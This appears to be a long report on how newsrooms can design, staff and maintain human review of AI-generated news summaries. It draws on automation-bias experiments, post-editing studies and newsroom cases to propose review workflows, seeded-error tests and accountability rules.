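The number of known errors depends on who is looking. The Washington Times found at least 20 withdrawn Bloomberg summaries through a Google search, and the New York Times found at least three dozen at about the same time. They could count them because Bloomberg marks such changes on its articles. The Bee deleted its faulty sentence without a correction, so a search for corrections would have missed it. A list built from published corrections therefore makes a newsroom that discloses its errors look worse than one that removes them silently.

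Chance also affects how widely such experiments become known. The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI to write its "cheats", which are 150-word news summaries. An error got through despite safeguards, according to Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*. A magazine about the journalism industry commissioned the article but never ran it. Fewer people would know about the experiment if Arana hadn't published the article independently.

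In other cases, outsiders can't tell whether AI was to blame. One Sheet, a newsletter from the site Mediaite that summarises other media newsletters, repeatedly published invented quotations and credited information to the wrong outlets. Its author, Colby Hall, told Semafor that the mistakes came from spreadsheet data-entry errors and that AI played only a limited part in the work. Mediaite suspended Hall pending an investigation. While a Cleveland.com reporter was on her honeymoon, the site put her name on a story she hadn't written. The story came from a desk that uses AI tools and has staff review the results, but a person could have added the wrong name. The total on any list of AI errors depends on whether its compiler includes cases like these.

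Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much AI text a publisher puts out. Mills Rodrigo cites a technical analysis that found AI-generated content in up to 20% of articles on the sites of the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star, both McClatchy papers. But only the newsroom can count the errors its editors caught, and only if it keeps the versions they rejected.

The kinds of error on such lists may also be unrepresentative. Invented or misattributed quotations recur, as in the Post's podcasts, the Carney story and the Ars Technica article. Models clearly produce them, but they are also unusually easy to expose, because the person named can deny having said the words. Summaries that omit a story's most important point, which Bergens Tidende considers a common problem, give no one a reason to write to the editor.

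### What translators leave uncorrected

Studies of translators avoid most of these problems. Translators were correcting machine drafts, a job known as *post-editing*, long before newsrooms had AI summaries. A researcher can give them a set of sentences, then compare the original, the machine's version and the corrected one to see which errors they fixed and which they left.

Post-editing often works well. In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013), professional translators worked from English into Arabic, French and German, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from a machine's draft. They worked faster and produced better translations with the draft, even though machine translation was much cruder then. Starting from a machine's text therefore doesn't necessarily make a professional careless.

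Better machine translation has made some of the remaining errors harder to correct. *The Impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by Student Translators* (Yamada, 2019) compared students' corrections of output from a newer system with earlier results from an older type of system. The newer output needed less editing, but its errors resembled those a person would make, and the students found them harder to deal with. A newer system is more likely than an older one to produce a good sentence that means something slightly different from the original, which is easier to miss than a garbled sentence.

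This is a reason for caution about the fixes at Bergens Tidende. Clumsy grammar is among the faults fixed most often, and it is also the easiest to see. If the newspaper's checkers are like Yamada's students, they would be most likely to leave in small errors of meaning in smooth sentences. But they are professionals and wrote the original, so they may do considerably better.

The machine's draft also influences the parts that nobody needs to correct. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared post-edited machine translations with translations made from scratch, across five language pairs. The post-edited translations were simpler, more standardised and closer to the patterns of the source language. These differences need not be errors. The translators accepted wording that was good enough but that they would not have written from scratch.

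For a news summary, the equivalent is the choice of what to mention. A reporter writing without AI has to decide which point matters most, while one who sees the AI's version first only has to decide whether its choice is acceptable, and many choices are. If the summary of a council meeting leads with the swimming pool, the reporter may approve it without asking whether the rise in council housing rents should have come first.

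Translators can also catch omissions more easily than editors who check summaries. A translation has to cover every sentence of the original, so a translator who compares the two texts side by side will usually notice if one is missing. A 60-word summary of a 500-word article leaves out most of the article on purpose, so an editor comparing the two won't see a gap where the important sentence should be.

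## Designing the approve and override step

Designing the review step for AI summaries means deciding who checks each summary, what that person sees first, how approval works, how much effort a rejection takes and what help the software gives. None of the experiments below took place in a newsroom, and most participants were students or people paid to take part online, so the results are better for choosing between designs than for predicting how many errors an editor would catch.

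### Who checks

A newsroom can assign the check to the reporter who wrote the story, a desk editor or both. The reporter is faster but can overlook wording that misleads anyone who wasn't there. Using both looks safest, because if each caught 70% of errors independently, together they would catch 91%.

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) used a version of their flying task to test whether a second person helps. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in two-person crews. In each crew, one student flew the plane and pressed all the buttons while the other solved multiplication problems, but both were responsible for watching the gauges and the map. The computer aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

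The crews did no better than the individuals. According to Skitka's report to NASA, the average was 1.85 missed events and 3.25 of the six wrong instructions followed (54%). If two people with that error rate had checked independently, both would have followed only about 29% of the wrong instructions, or fewer than two.

This doesn't prove a double sign-off is useless. The crew members shared a screen and one of them was busy with arithmetic, whereas a desk editor usually checks a summary separately, after the reporter. But an editor who can see that the reporter approved a summary has a reason to read it less carefully, and so does a reporter who knows an editor will check it next.

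The two checks are more likely to be independent if neither person sees the other's decision and each answers a different question. The reporter can confirm that the summary matches what happened, and the editor can confirm that someone who reads only the summary will understand it correctly. Each should also be responsible for the accuracy of their own check. *Check the box!*, a study of software for selecting job applicants, cites an earlier flight simulation in which making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias.

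The editor's check takes a minute or two per story at Bergens Tidende, so a newsroom with many summaries may want to check only those where an error would do serious harm.

### What the checker sees first

Many systems show the suggestion immediately, with one button to confirm it and another to change it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) imitated a Catalan system of this kind that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

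In the first experiment, 150 participants from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave verdicts that fitted the statements in the first two cases but contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

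Most of this advantage then disappeared. When they saw the wrong verdict and had to confirm or change it, only 43% of the people who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict outright, and most of those who got the case wrong answered "medium" instead. An editor might similarly respond to a wrong summary by making it vaguer ("Council acts on pool") instead of correcting it.

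A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, found the same pattern. Judging first made people more accurate until they saw the wrong advice, and then the two groups did equally badly.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a benefit that lasted until the final decision. Their 199 online participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, then replace it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. In some versions, its suggestion appeared at once. In others, people saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

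| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion delayed | 57% | 27% |

The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly. Taken together, they cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48% without reducing overall accuracy. People with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Participants found the delayed versions more complex to use.

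A newsroom can also show editors the article before the summary. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 online participants rated four products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary that sometimes contradicted the reviews. The summary shifted people's attitude to a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, so reading them second could still correct a first impression.

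The participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. An editor who is sure that a summary had no influence may be wrong. The effect on editors is probably smaller, because an opinion of a camera is easier to sway than knowledge of how a council voted.

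It is probably best for the checker to read the article first, type its main point on a line, and only then see the summary. The line should stay on the screen, because people may change their first judgement after seeing the AI's advice. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists had already made their own estimates and still moved about halfway to the AI's. If the line and the summary conflict and the checker isn't sure why, a colleague can decide. Agudo and colleagues similarly propose that a person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion and someone else settles any disagreement.

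Answering first adds little time if the checker was going to read the article anyway. In Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment, it added three seconds per decision for people without a timer. For a checker who would otherwise have skipped the article, it adds the 75 seconds or more needed to read it.

### How the checker approves

A button that approves the whole queue lets an editor accept every suggestion in a second without checking any of them. Asking for a separate decision on each item seems an obvious improvement. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether it is, and whether asking for a written reason helps more.

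Students in a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. An AI model then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed ones cited an invented or misapplied theory, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results or proposed the wrong structure. A note on the screen warned that AI content can include mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three ways of responding:

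| | One choice for the whole batch | A decision on each | A decision and a written reason for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 65 | 64 |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 32% | 31% | 16% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | – | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | – | 81% | 86% |
| Median time, students who didn't accept all eight | – | 120 seconds | 297 seconds |

A technical fault caused the gaps in the first column. Students with the batch screen could accept all the suggestions, none or some, but those who chose "some" could not then select more than one. The researchers therefore used only the initial choice and left these students out of the main comparison of 129.

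Separate decisions alone did almost nothing to stop students from accepting everything. Written reasons made students less likely to accept each of the four flawed suggestions. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones, though that could be chance. A newsroom wants this result, in which editors catch more flawed suggestions without rejecting more sound ones.

The students' reasons were often shallow. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed one. Of those who rejected the invented theory, 14 mentioned a factual problem, while 18 objected only that it was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it. Those 18 might well have accepted an invented theory that supported them. Similarly, an editor who cuts a made-up quotation because it is dull has removed the error by luck.

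The requirement may have worked because writing a reason takes time, or because being asked for one hints that something may be wrong. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects, though they note that students did not become more suspicious of the sound suggestions. Half of the suggestions were flawed, so the percentages don't carry over to a newsroom. An editor whose software is right 19 times out of 20 might soon start entering a stock reason, such as "fine", every time.

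A general reminder takes less work but probably doesn't help. In Skitka's crew experiment, half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, and it made no difference. Telling people beforehand that they must verify each instruction didn't significantly help either. Training that explained errors of omission and commission reduced the average number of wrong instructions participants followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they still missed as many events that the aid didn't announce.

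A newsroom that asks for a reason should therefore ask something specific, such as which sentence in the article supports the summary's main claim. Tao and colleagues also recommend more specific prompts, although they didn't test any. Among students who didn't accept everything, giving a reason added about 22 seconds per decision. For 200 summaries a day, that adds about 73 minutes, so it makes sense to require reasons only for sensitive stories.

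### What a rejection costs

*SimClinician (2025)* describes a simulated tool for psychologists in which confirming the AI's recommendation takes one click, but overriding it requires an extra step to attest to the decision. The designers wanted to discourage impulsive changes. In a newsroom, the same design would discourage the overrides that review is meant to produce. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people rejected fewer wrong numbers just because they had to type in the correct ones.

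An editor who is short of time will reject a summary only if

*chance of an error × cost of a published error > cost of rejecting*

Suppose the newsroom spends an hour on corrections and complaints after publishing an error. If an editor who rejects a summary has to spend five minutes writing a new one, rejecting it is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above one in 12. If the editor can drop the summary in ten seconds, rejecting it is worthwhile when the chance is above one in 360. An editor with a mild doubt would therefore approve the summary in the first system and drop it in the second.

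Making suggestions easier to reject will also produce more false overrides. This hardly matters for summaries, because an article can run without one. But every article needs a headline, so if an editor rejects all the software's headlines, the system should restore the one the reporter wrote.

If approvals don't require a reason, overrides shouldn't either. Tao and colleagues asked for one in both cases, which kept the effort roughly equal.

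Leaving the final fields blank can also make approval a little harder. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, built a tool that suggests comments for teaching assistants to give on students' essays. The suggestions appear beside the essay, but the boxes for the final comments and scores start empty, so nothing reaches a student until a teaching assistant has confirmed it. Teaching assistants can easily adopt, edit or dismiss each suggestion.

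Eleven teaching assistants used the tool in an economics course with 354 students, and the trial covered 1,366 essays. Students revised their essays better after AI-assisted comments than after comments the assistants wrote unaided. The assistants reported that the AI's mistakes were easy to find and correct. The trial shows that people can work this way on many texts. It had no version with the boxes already filled in, so it can't show how much the blank boxes contributed.

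### What help the checker gets

Reviewers often have to search a long document for one fact, and software can do the searching. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this on debt cases from Los Angeles in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the company that sued, but staff must first check that the company's papers, which average 55 pages, meet a list of legal requirements.

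The researchers built an assistant that judges whether each requirement is met and quotes the passages it relied on, with links to the pages. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. They gained most where they had to search for evidence:

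| What reviewers had to check | Right without the assistant | Right with it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim was too late | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Whether the company asked for more than in its original complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some that unaided students got right. Nobody tried the assistant without its quotations, so the experiment can't show how much the links to the source helped. The students also had ten minutes per case, while court staff have about four. (When the ten minutes ran out, the system marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. A newsroom should avoid that default.)

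The assistant discarded any quotation it couldn't find in the case files. A summary tool could easily check quotations against the article in the same way, which would block any that nobody in the article had said.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared ten kinds of help for people checking whether AI-written sentences were true. People relied too much on the AI system helping them when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. Those shown only search results and selected quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong, but this help stopped working as people gained practice.

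Explanations may not help people resist bad advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment with an aid that recommended manoeuvres. People followed its wrong recommendations 61% of the time when they could see its reasoning and 51% when they couldn't. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that showing an explanation helps people spot mistakes.

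Confidence scores are more useful for deciding which items need a longer check than for showing to the person checking. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, telling people how confident the AI was made no significant difference. Jain and colleagues instead used confidence to divide up the work. Their AI system judged 88% of the sentences correctly overall, compared with 81% for the majority verdict of several people. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people scored 71% and the AI 61%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89%, and to 91% when people also saw the evidence. Before dividing work this way, a newsroom would have to find out whether its own software's confidence scores are lower when it is wrong.

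Offering several options has limits too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks (2026)* tested showing people an AI model's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by five points, which could be chance, on questions it got wrong. The paper treats this gap as a sign of overreliance, though seeing the two answers didn't make people less accurate. The gap did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. For a council story, an editor could answer "What did the council vote for?" and "When does it take effect?" before choosing from three suggested headlines.

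With any of these aids, the checker may rubber-stamp the aid's work instead of reviewing the summary. Suppose a summary says the council has approved a stadium, and the software highlights the sentence in the article that supports this. The next sentence in the article says the plan depends on a government loan. An editor who reads only the highlighted sentence will approve a misleading summary after apparently checking the source. The link should therefore open the whole article at the highlighted sentence.

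A machine pre-check, such as VG's second model, can have the same effect if the editor sees a green tick. Flagging only the doubtful summaries doesn't solve this, because an unflagged summary also looks cleared. The pre-check can reject bad summaries before anyone sees them, but it should leave the rest unmarked.

### A worked design for AI summaries

Suppose a newsroom publishes 60 AI summaries a day, each condensing a 500-word article by one of its own reporters into 60 words. Fifteen of the summaries are sensitive because they concern crime, health, elections or a serious accusation. The newsroom never delays an article to wait for its summary, and if nobody approves the summary, it runs the article without one.

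| Step | Decision | Summaries | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software looks in the article for every name, number and quotation in the summary | Rewrite the summary if one is missing; show no mark if it passes | All 60 | None for staff |
| The reporter types the story's main point before seeing the summary | What matters most? | All 60 | 15 seconds |
| The reporter reads the summary beside that line, with links to the article | Approve, correct or drop it | All 60 | 30 seconds |
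| A desk editor reads the article, then the summary, without seeing the reporter's decision | Would someone who read only the summary understand the story correctly? | 15 sensitive ones | 84 seconds |
| The editor copies the sentence that supports the most damaging claim | Approve or drop it | 15 sensitive ones | 22 seconds |

A sensitive summary runs only if the reporter and the editor approve the same wording, so if the reporter corrects it, it goes back to the editor. If they disagree, the newsroom drops the summary. Approving and dropping take one click each.

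In the swimming-pool case, the reporter types "council to consult on closing pool" and then sees a summary that says the council voted to close it. The reporter can see the conflict and follow the link to the paragraph about the vote. The typed line can also show that the summary emphasizes the wrong thing. If the reporter types "council rents to rise" and the summary leads with the pool, the reporter has a reason to change the summary even if it has no factual errors.

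The reporters' checks take 45 minutes a day in total and the editor's take about 27. If one summary in ten needs a one-minute correction, that adds six minutes, bringing the total to about 78. A single desk editor who read all 60 articles and summaries would need 84 minutes. Giving every summary both checks would take more than two and a half hours.

The reading time assumes a fast 400 words a minute, and the 22 seconds come from Tao and colleagues' students. The reporters' times are guesses that a newsroom should replace with its own after a week's trial. Nobody has tested this combination of steps, and the reporter's check requires the person who wrote the story. To check a summary of a press release or a council document, someone has to read the source first, and the work grows quickly if the text has no single source. Jain and colleagues' unaided participants checked about 25 sentences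 an hour, so a four-sentence summary would take them almost ten minutes.

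## Keeping the check working over months

A review step that works in its first week can fail by its sixth month even if nobody changes the procedure. Editors come to trust the software, its errors become less frequent and change in kind, the supplier replaces the model, and the newsroom publishes more.

Jan Stian Vold told Trattner that the summaries at Bergens Tidende have kept improving as the models have. This helps readers but gives checkers less practice at catching errors. If 20 reporters share 60 summaries a day and one in ten needs a fix, each reporter meets a faulty one about every three working days. If one in 50 does, it's about every 17 working days. People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that oversight can then become "procedural theater", in which a person is present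 but checks too little to protect anyone. The piece is a commentary and doesn't measure how quickly this happens, so a newsroom has to track that itself.

### A monthly test with a stated limit

The simplest routine is to repeat the catch-rate test with seeded errors every month. The newsroom should decide beforehand what counts as a failure, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

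Suppose the desk gets two seeded errors a day, or 40 a month, and caught 80% of them at launch. The newsroom counts 26 or fewer catches in a month as a failure.

| True catch rate | Chance of failing the test in a given month |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 79% |

This limit rarely raises a false alarm and usually detects a collapse within a month or two. On average, a decline to 70% would take a little over three months to detect.

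The seeds have to change as the software's own errors change, or the score can stay high while the review gets worse.

The test of a tool that suggests story leads also has to cover what the tool left out. The Baltimore Banner's News Detector monitors more than 100 sources in Maryland and gives editors a ranked list. According to Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026*, the Banner stressed the need to measure both false positives and misses. An editor could look up ten stories that rivals broke that month and check whether the tool had the source but ranked the lead too low.

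### Re-testing after every model change

A new model can make fewer mistakes than the old one but still make some that reviewers are likely to miss. Suppose a newsroom keeps a fixed set of 200 articles, with notes on what each summary must get right, and tests every new model on it. The old model got 12 summaries wrong. The new one gets eight wrong, having fixed ten of the old errors and added six new ones. The improvement could easily be chance. The six new errors deserve more attention than the total, because reviewers have spent months learning to spot the old ones.

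Scores published by AI companies can't replace this test. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) cites a paper by OpenAI researchers finding that common tests reward a model for guessing when it should decline to answer. A newsroom would usually rather have no summary than a guess.

USA Today learned the value of written criteria while developing a tool that helps journalists file public records requests. Even slight errors mattered because officials can reject a request that cites the wrong statute, and the tool kept making errors through months of development. Jessica Davis, the company's vice president of AI product, found that asking journalists for a thumbs up or down didn't work and that they were too busy for detailed forms. The team then defined a successful request with a group of journalists and measured the tool against that definition. The tool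 was in production within a week, according to GXpress' *USA Today’s Davis* (2026). Davis gave no error rates, so this is better evidence that criteria speed up development than that they make a tool accurate.

A newsroom that buys its software can put testing in the contract. The Reuters Institute reported that Factchequeado, which checks facts for Spanish speakers in the United States, negotiated regular automated tests with its chatbot supplier and also runs its own evaluation every two weeks. A buyer should also ask for notice of model changes so it knows when to re-test.

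### A ceiling on volume

The worked design for 60 summaries takes about 78 minutes of staff time a day, or 1.3 minutes per summary. At that rate, staff can review at most 69 summaries a day in the 90 minutes available. A manager who wants to add summaries to the sports pages has to find more review time or cut summaries elsewhere. The Indian site Scroll already limits how much AI-assisted work its staff review.

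The Financial Times planned to extend its editor-reviewed summaries to around 5% of articles and then monitor reader engagement, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. Starting small keeps the workload manageable, but engagement is the wrong measure for deciding whether to expand, because readers may engage just as much with an inaccurate summary.

### When to restore fuller review or withdraw the tool

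The newsroom then needs to write down what happens when a test fails or the volume gets too high. These rules would suit the newsroom with 60 summaries:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The desk catches 26 or fewer of 40 seeded errors | A desk editor reads every article and summary until the desk passes a monthly test |
| The supplier changes the model | A desk editor does the same until the new model passes the 200-article test |
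| The day's summaries reach the ceiling | Further articles run without one |
| An invented quotation or false accusation reaches readers | Summaries stop for that kind of story until somebody finds out why the checks missed it |
| The desk fails two monthly tests in a row | The newsroom withdraws the tool |

Fuller review would take an editor about an hour more each day. If the desk fails again even with that extra hour, more checking of the same kind is unlikely to help.

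Sometimes the newsroom can take away only the part of the task that the software does badly. American City Business Journals, which searches public records for stories, at first let a model do the arithmetic, but the model made up numbers. Consumer Reports noted that ordinary code now does the calculations. That is much more reliable than asking an editor to notice a wrong total.

Mediaite's One Sheet newsletter shows why the rules should depend on results, not causes. The newsletter became increasingly error-prone in the four months after its launch, according to Semafor's *Writer of media newsletter recapping media newsletters suspended after errors*. In February Mediaite apologised to the media company Status for attributing false quotations to it, and One Sheet later misquoted Status again. The newsletter's author blamed data entry, not AI, but a rule that paused the newsletter after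 the first false quotation would have applied in either case.

Poynter's *Public AI ethics guidelines* (2025), a template that newsrooms can adapt, tells readers that editors review AI products and that the newsroom builds these products so they can be turned off or bypassed. A newsroom that makes this promise should also know what problems would lead it to turn a product off.

### Faults that show only in the total

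A reviewer can approve every item correctly and still miss a fault in the output as a whole. James Fletcher of the BBC gave the example of translations that favour male pronouns, a bias that nobody can detect from a single text.

Arithmetic supports his point. Suppose the original language doesn't mark gender, and software chooses "he" 55% of the time where a good translator would choose it 50%. In 100 texts, an editor would see "he" about 55 times instead of 50, a difference that chance often produces. In 10,000 texts, the count would be about 5,500 instead of 5,000, which chance can't plausibly explain. A newsroom would need roughly 800 texts to be likely to detect a skew of this size.

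Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, distinguished in comments to the Reuters Institute between reviewing a single output in isolation and looking across all outputs, where patterns are visible. Lindskow thinks the second kind of review is always worth adding and will become more necessary as generative AI improves and newsrooms rely on it more.

News summaries could easily have a fault of this kind. Suppose 200 of a month's articles include a denial by somebody accused of wrongdoing, and 130 of the summaries leave it out. An editor could defend almost any one of those omissions, because each summary has only 60 words. Together they mean that the newspaper's summaries of these articles usually give only the accusation. Changing the software's instructions once would do more good than correcting 130 summaries, but somebody has to count the omissions first to see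 the pattern.

Editors still have to interpret the patterns they find. When Martin Schori worked at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, figures showed that women read relatively little of its politics coverage. Schori thought the way the paper covered politics was a more likely reason than women disliking the subject. Pronoun counts need the same care, since coverage in a month dominated by men's football will mention many more men than women.

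Looking at patterns can't replace checking individual items. The monthly total is available only after publication, and one summary that accuses the wrong person of murder will hardly change it.

### Sharing review hours by risk

When there isn't time to check everything, the newsroom has to choose. Imagine a site that publishes 200 summaries a day, of which 40 are high-risk (crime, health and elections) and 160 are low-risk (such as match reports and event listings). One editor has two hours. At 99 seconds each, that is enough for 72 checks. Assume that 2% of the summaries in both groups are wrong and that the editor catches 80% of the errors in the summaries they check. Over 20 working days, the results would be:

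| How the editor uses the time | High-risk errors published | Low-risk errors published |
|---|---|---|
| Checks 36% of each group | 11 | 46 |
| Checks all high-risk items and 20% of the others | 3 | 54 |
| Checks only high-risk items, in 66 minutes | 3 | 64 |

The first two plans publish the same total, 57 errors. The second is better because it exchanges eight serious errors for eight minor ones.

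The third plan saves nearly an hour a day but lets through ten more minor errors a month. It also leaves the newsroom without a check on most of its output. Under the second plan, the editor reads 640 low-risk summaries a month and finds about ten errors. If a new model doubled the error rate, the editor would find about 20 and would probably notice the change. The newsroom wouldn't learn of that increase under the third plan until readers complained.

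Some items are also wrongly classed as low-risk. A match report may mention a doping allegation, and an event listing may give the wrong address for a vaccination clinic. The editor should randomly choose which low-risk items to check, because checking only those that look doubtful would miss the misclassified ones that look harmless. In the EU, unreviewed summaries on matters of public interest will also need an AI label.

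Risk depends on how often the software is wrong as well as on how much harm an error does:

*value of a check = chance of an error × catch rate × harm done by the error ÷ time the check takes*

If event listings are wrong one time in five and court summaries one time in 100, the editor's next hour is better spent on the listings unless an error in a court summary does more than 20 times as much harm as one in a listing. This assumes that both take equally long to check and that the editor is equally good at catching errors in each.

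### Does holding editors accountable help?

Managers may hope that editors will check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on students in their simulated flying task. They held some students accountable for overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, some for response speed and some for keeping the target centred. The remaining students were not held accountable for anything.

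Students held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Those held accountable for speed or steering did not show the same benefit. An editor who has to explain why summaries were late is in much the same position as the students held accountable for speed.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that holding airline pilots accountable in a simulator made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But those pilots may have been more careful to begin with, so this doesn't show that a manager can make people feel accountable.

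Two other experiments on accountability gave mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, people who expected to justify their strategy took longer to decide and did worse at their own part of a shared task, although their AI partners did better. Accountability therefore probably helps most when editors answer for accuracy and have enough time to be accurate.

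### When the editor takes the blame

Accountability can also be unfair. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

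One of her cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own emergency braking was disabled. The driver may have been looking at a phone, so she may bear some blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a system that rarely required intervention, a task people do badly.

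An editor with 27 seconds for each summary is in a similar position. The New York Times reporter who published an invented quotation presumably chose to use the AI tool and could have looked for the original remark. The Sacramento Bee's reporters were reviewing output from a tool their company had introduced. It would be unfair to blame them all equally just because each was the last to check.

The best reply to Elish is that somebody still has to answer for the text. A person falsely accused in a summary needs someone to demand a correction from, and a court needs someone it can hold liable. If the supplier, the product team, the reporter and the editor can each blame the others, the error may stay online. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error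 rather than the system designers'.

American aviation law partly answers this by making the pilot in command both directly responsible for an aircraft and the "final authority" over its operation. Elish objects that automation has taken over much of the pilot's control but none of the responsibility. Even so, a newsroom that makes an editor responsible without giving them final authority treats the editor more harshly than the rule treats the pilot. The publishing company can answer to readers and courts, as EU law allows, and then work out internally who could have prevented the error.

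Records make that easier. Elish contrasts her cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators escaped most of the blame, partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. A newsroom investigating a bad summary should be able to look up which model wrote it, how many other summaries were waiting for review, and how long the editor had to check it.

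### Can a review rule make a bad tool acceptable?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a more radical objection. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that most evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect. Judges, for example, often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant, which leads to more detention. Green argues that oversight rules therefore give false reassurance and let an agency adopt a flawed tool, then blame front-line staff when it fails.

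Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief called the case "a horrible investigation". The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green says it is harder to judge an algorithm's prediction than to make one. This argument is weaker for summaries than for predictions about people, because an editor can check a summary against the article, while a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. At Bergens Tidende, Vold's estimates suggest that checking a short version takes a reporter less time than writing one. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors, so even in government the evidence isn't all negative. His argument applies better to story rankings, which have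 no source to check against, and to alerts that an editor approves in six seconds.

Newsroom managers can be falsely reassured too, launching a tool they would never run unsupervised because an editor reads everything, although nobody has measured what the editor catches. Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. A newsroom could similarly require a measured catch rate before launch and show the result to the staff who will do the reviewing. For routine decisions that need little discretion, Green would let a trustworthy algorithm do most or all of the work, which is consistent with reading only a sample of the match reports.

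### What managers owe the editor

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats organisations as a source of automation bias, alongside users and technical design. So a manager who wants an editor to take responsibility for reviewing also has duties.

The manager should give the editor enough time to check each summary properly, even in the busiest hour. When summaries arrive faster than the editor can check them, the remaining articles should run without summaries until somebody is free.

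The editor also needs authority to stop publication. The editor on duty should be able to drop a summary without asking permission, and to switch off the tool for a whole section until a manager has looked at the problem. When Wikipedia began testing machine-generated summaries at the top of some articles, its volunteer editors objected so strongly that the site ended the pilot a day after launch, according to Fast Company Middle East. It surely helped that no boss could punish them for objecting.

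Editors need explicit protection from penalties for overriding suggestions. An editor who catches most errors will also reject some sound summaries, and a manager who complains about each mistaken rejection will teach the editor to approve. Managers shouldn't rank editors by speed or by how few suggestions they reject. If an editor's false override rate looks high, a colleague can go through some of the rejected summaries with them. The editor may be too suspicious, or may have noticed a new kind of error that the monthly test doesn't yet include.
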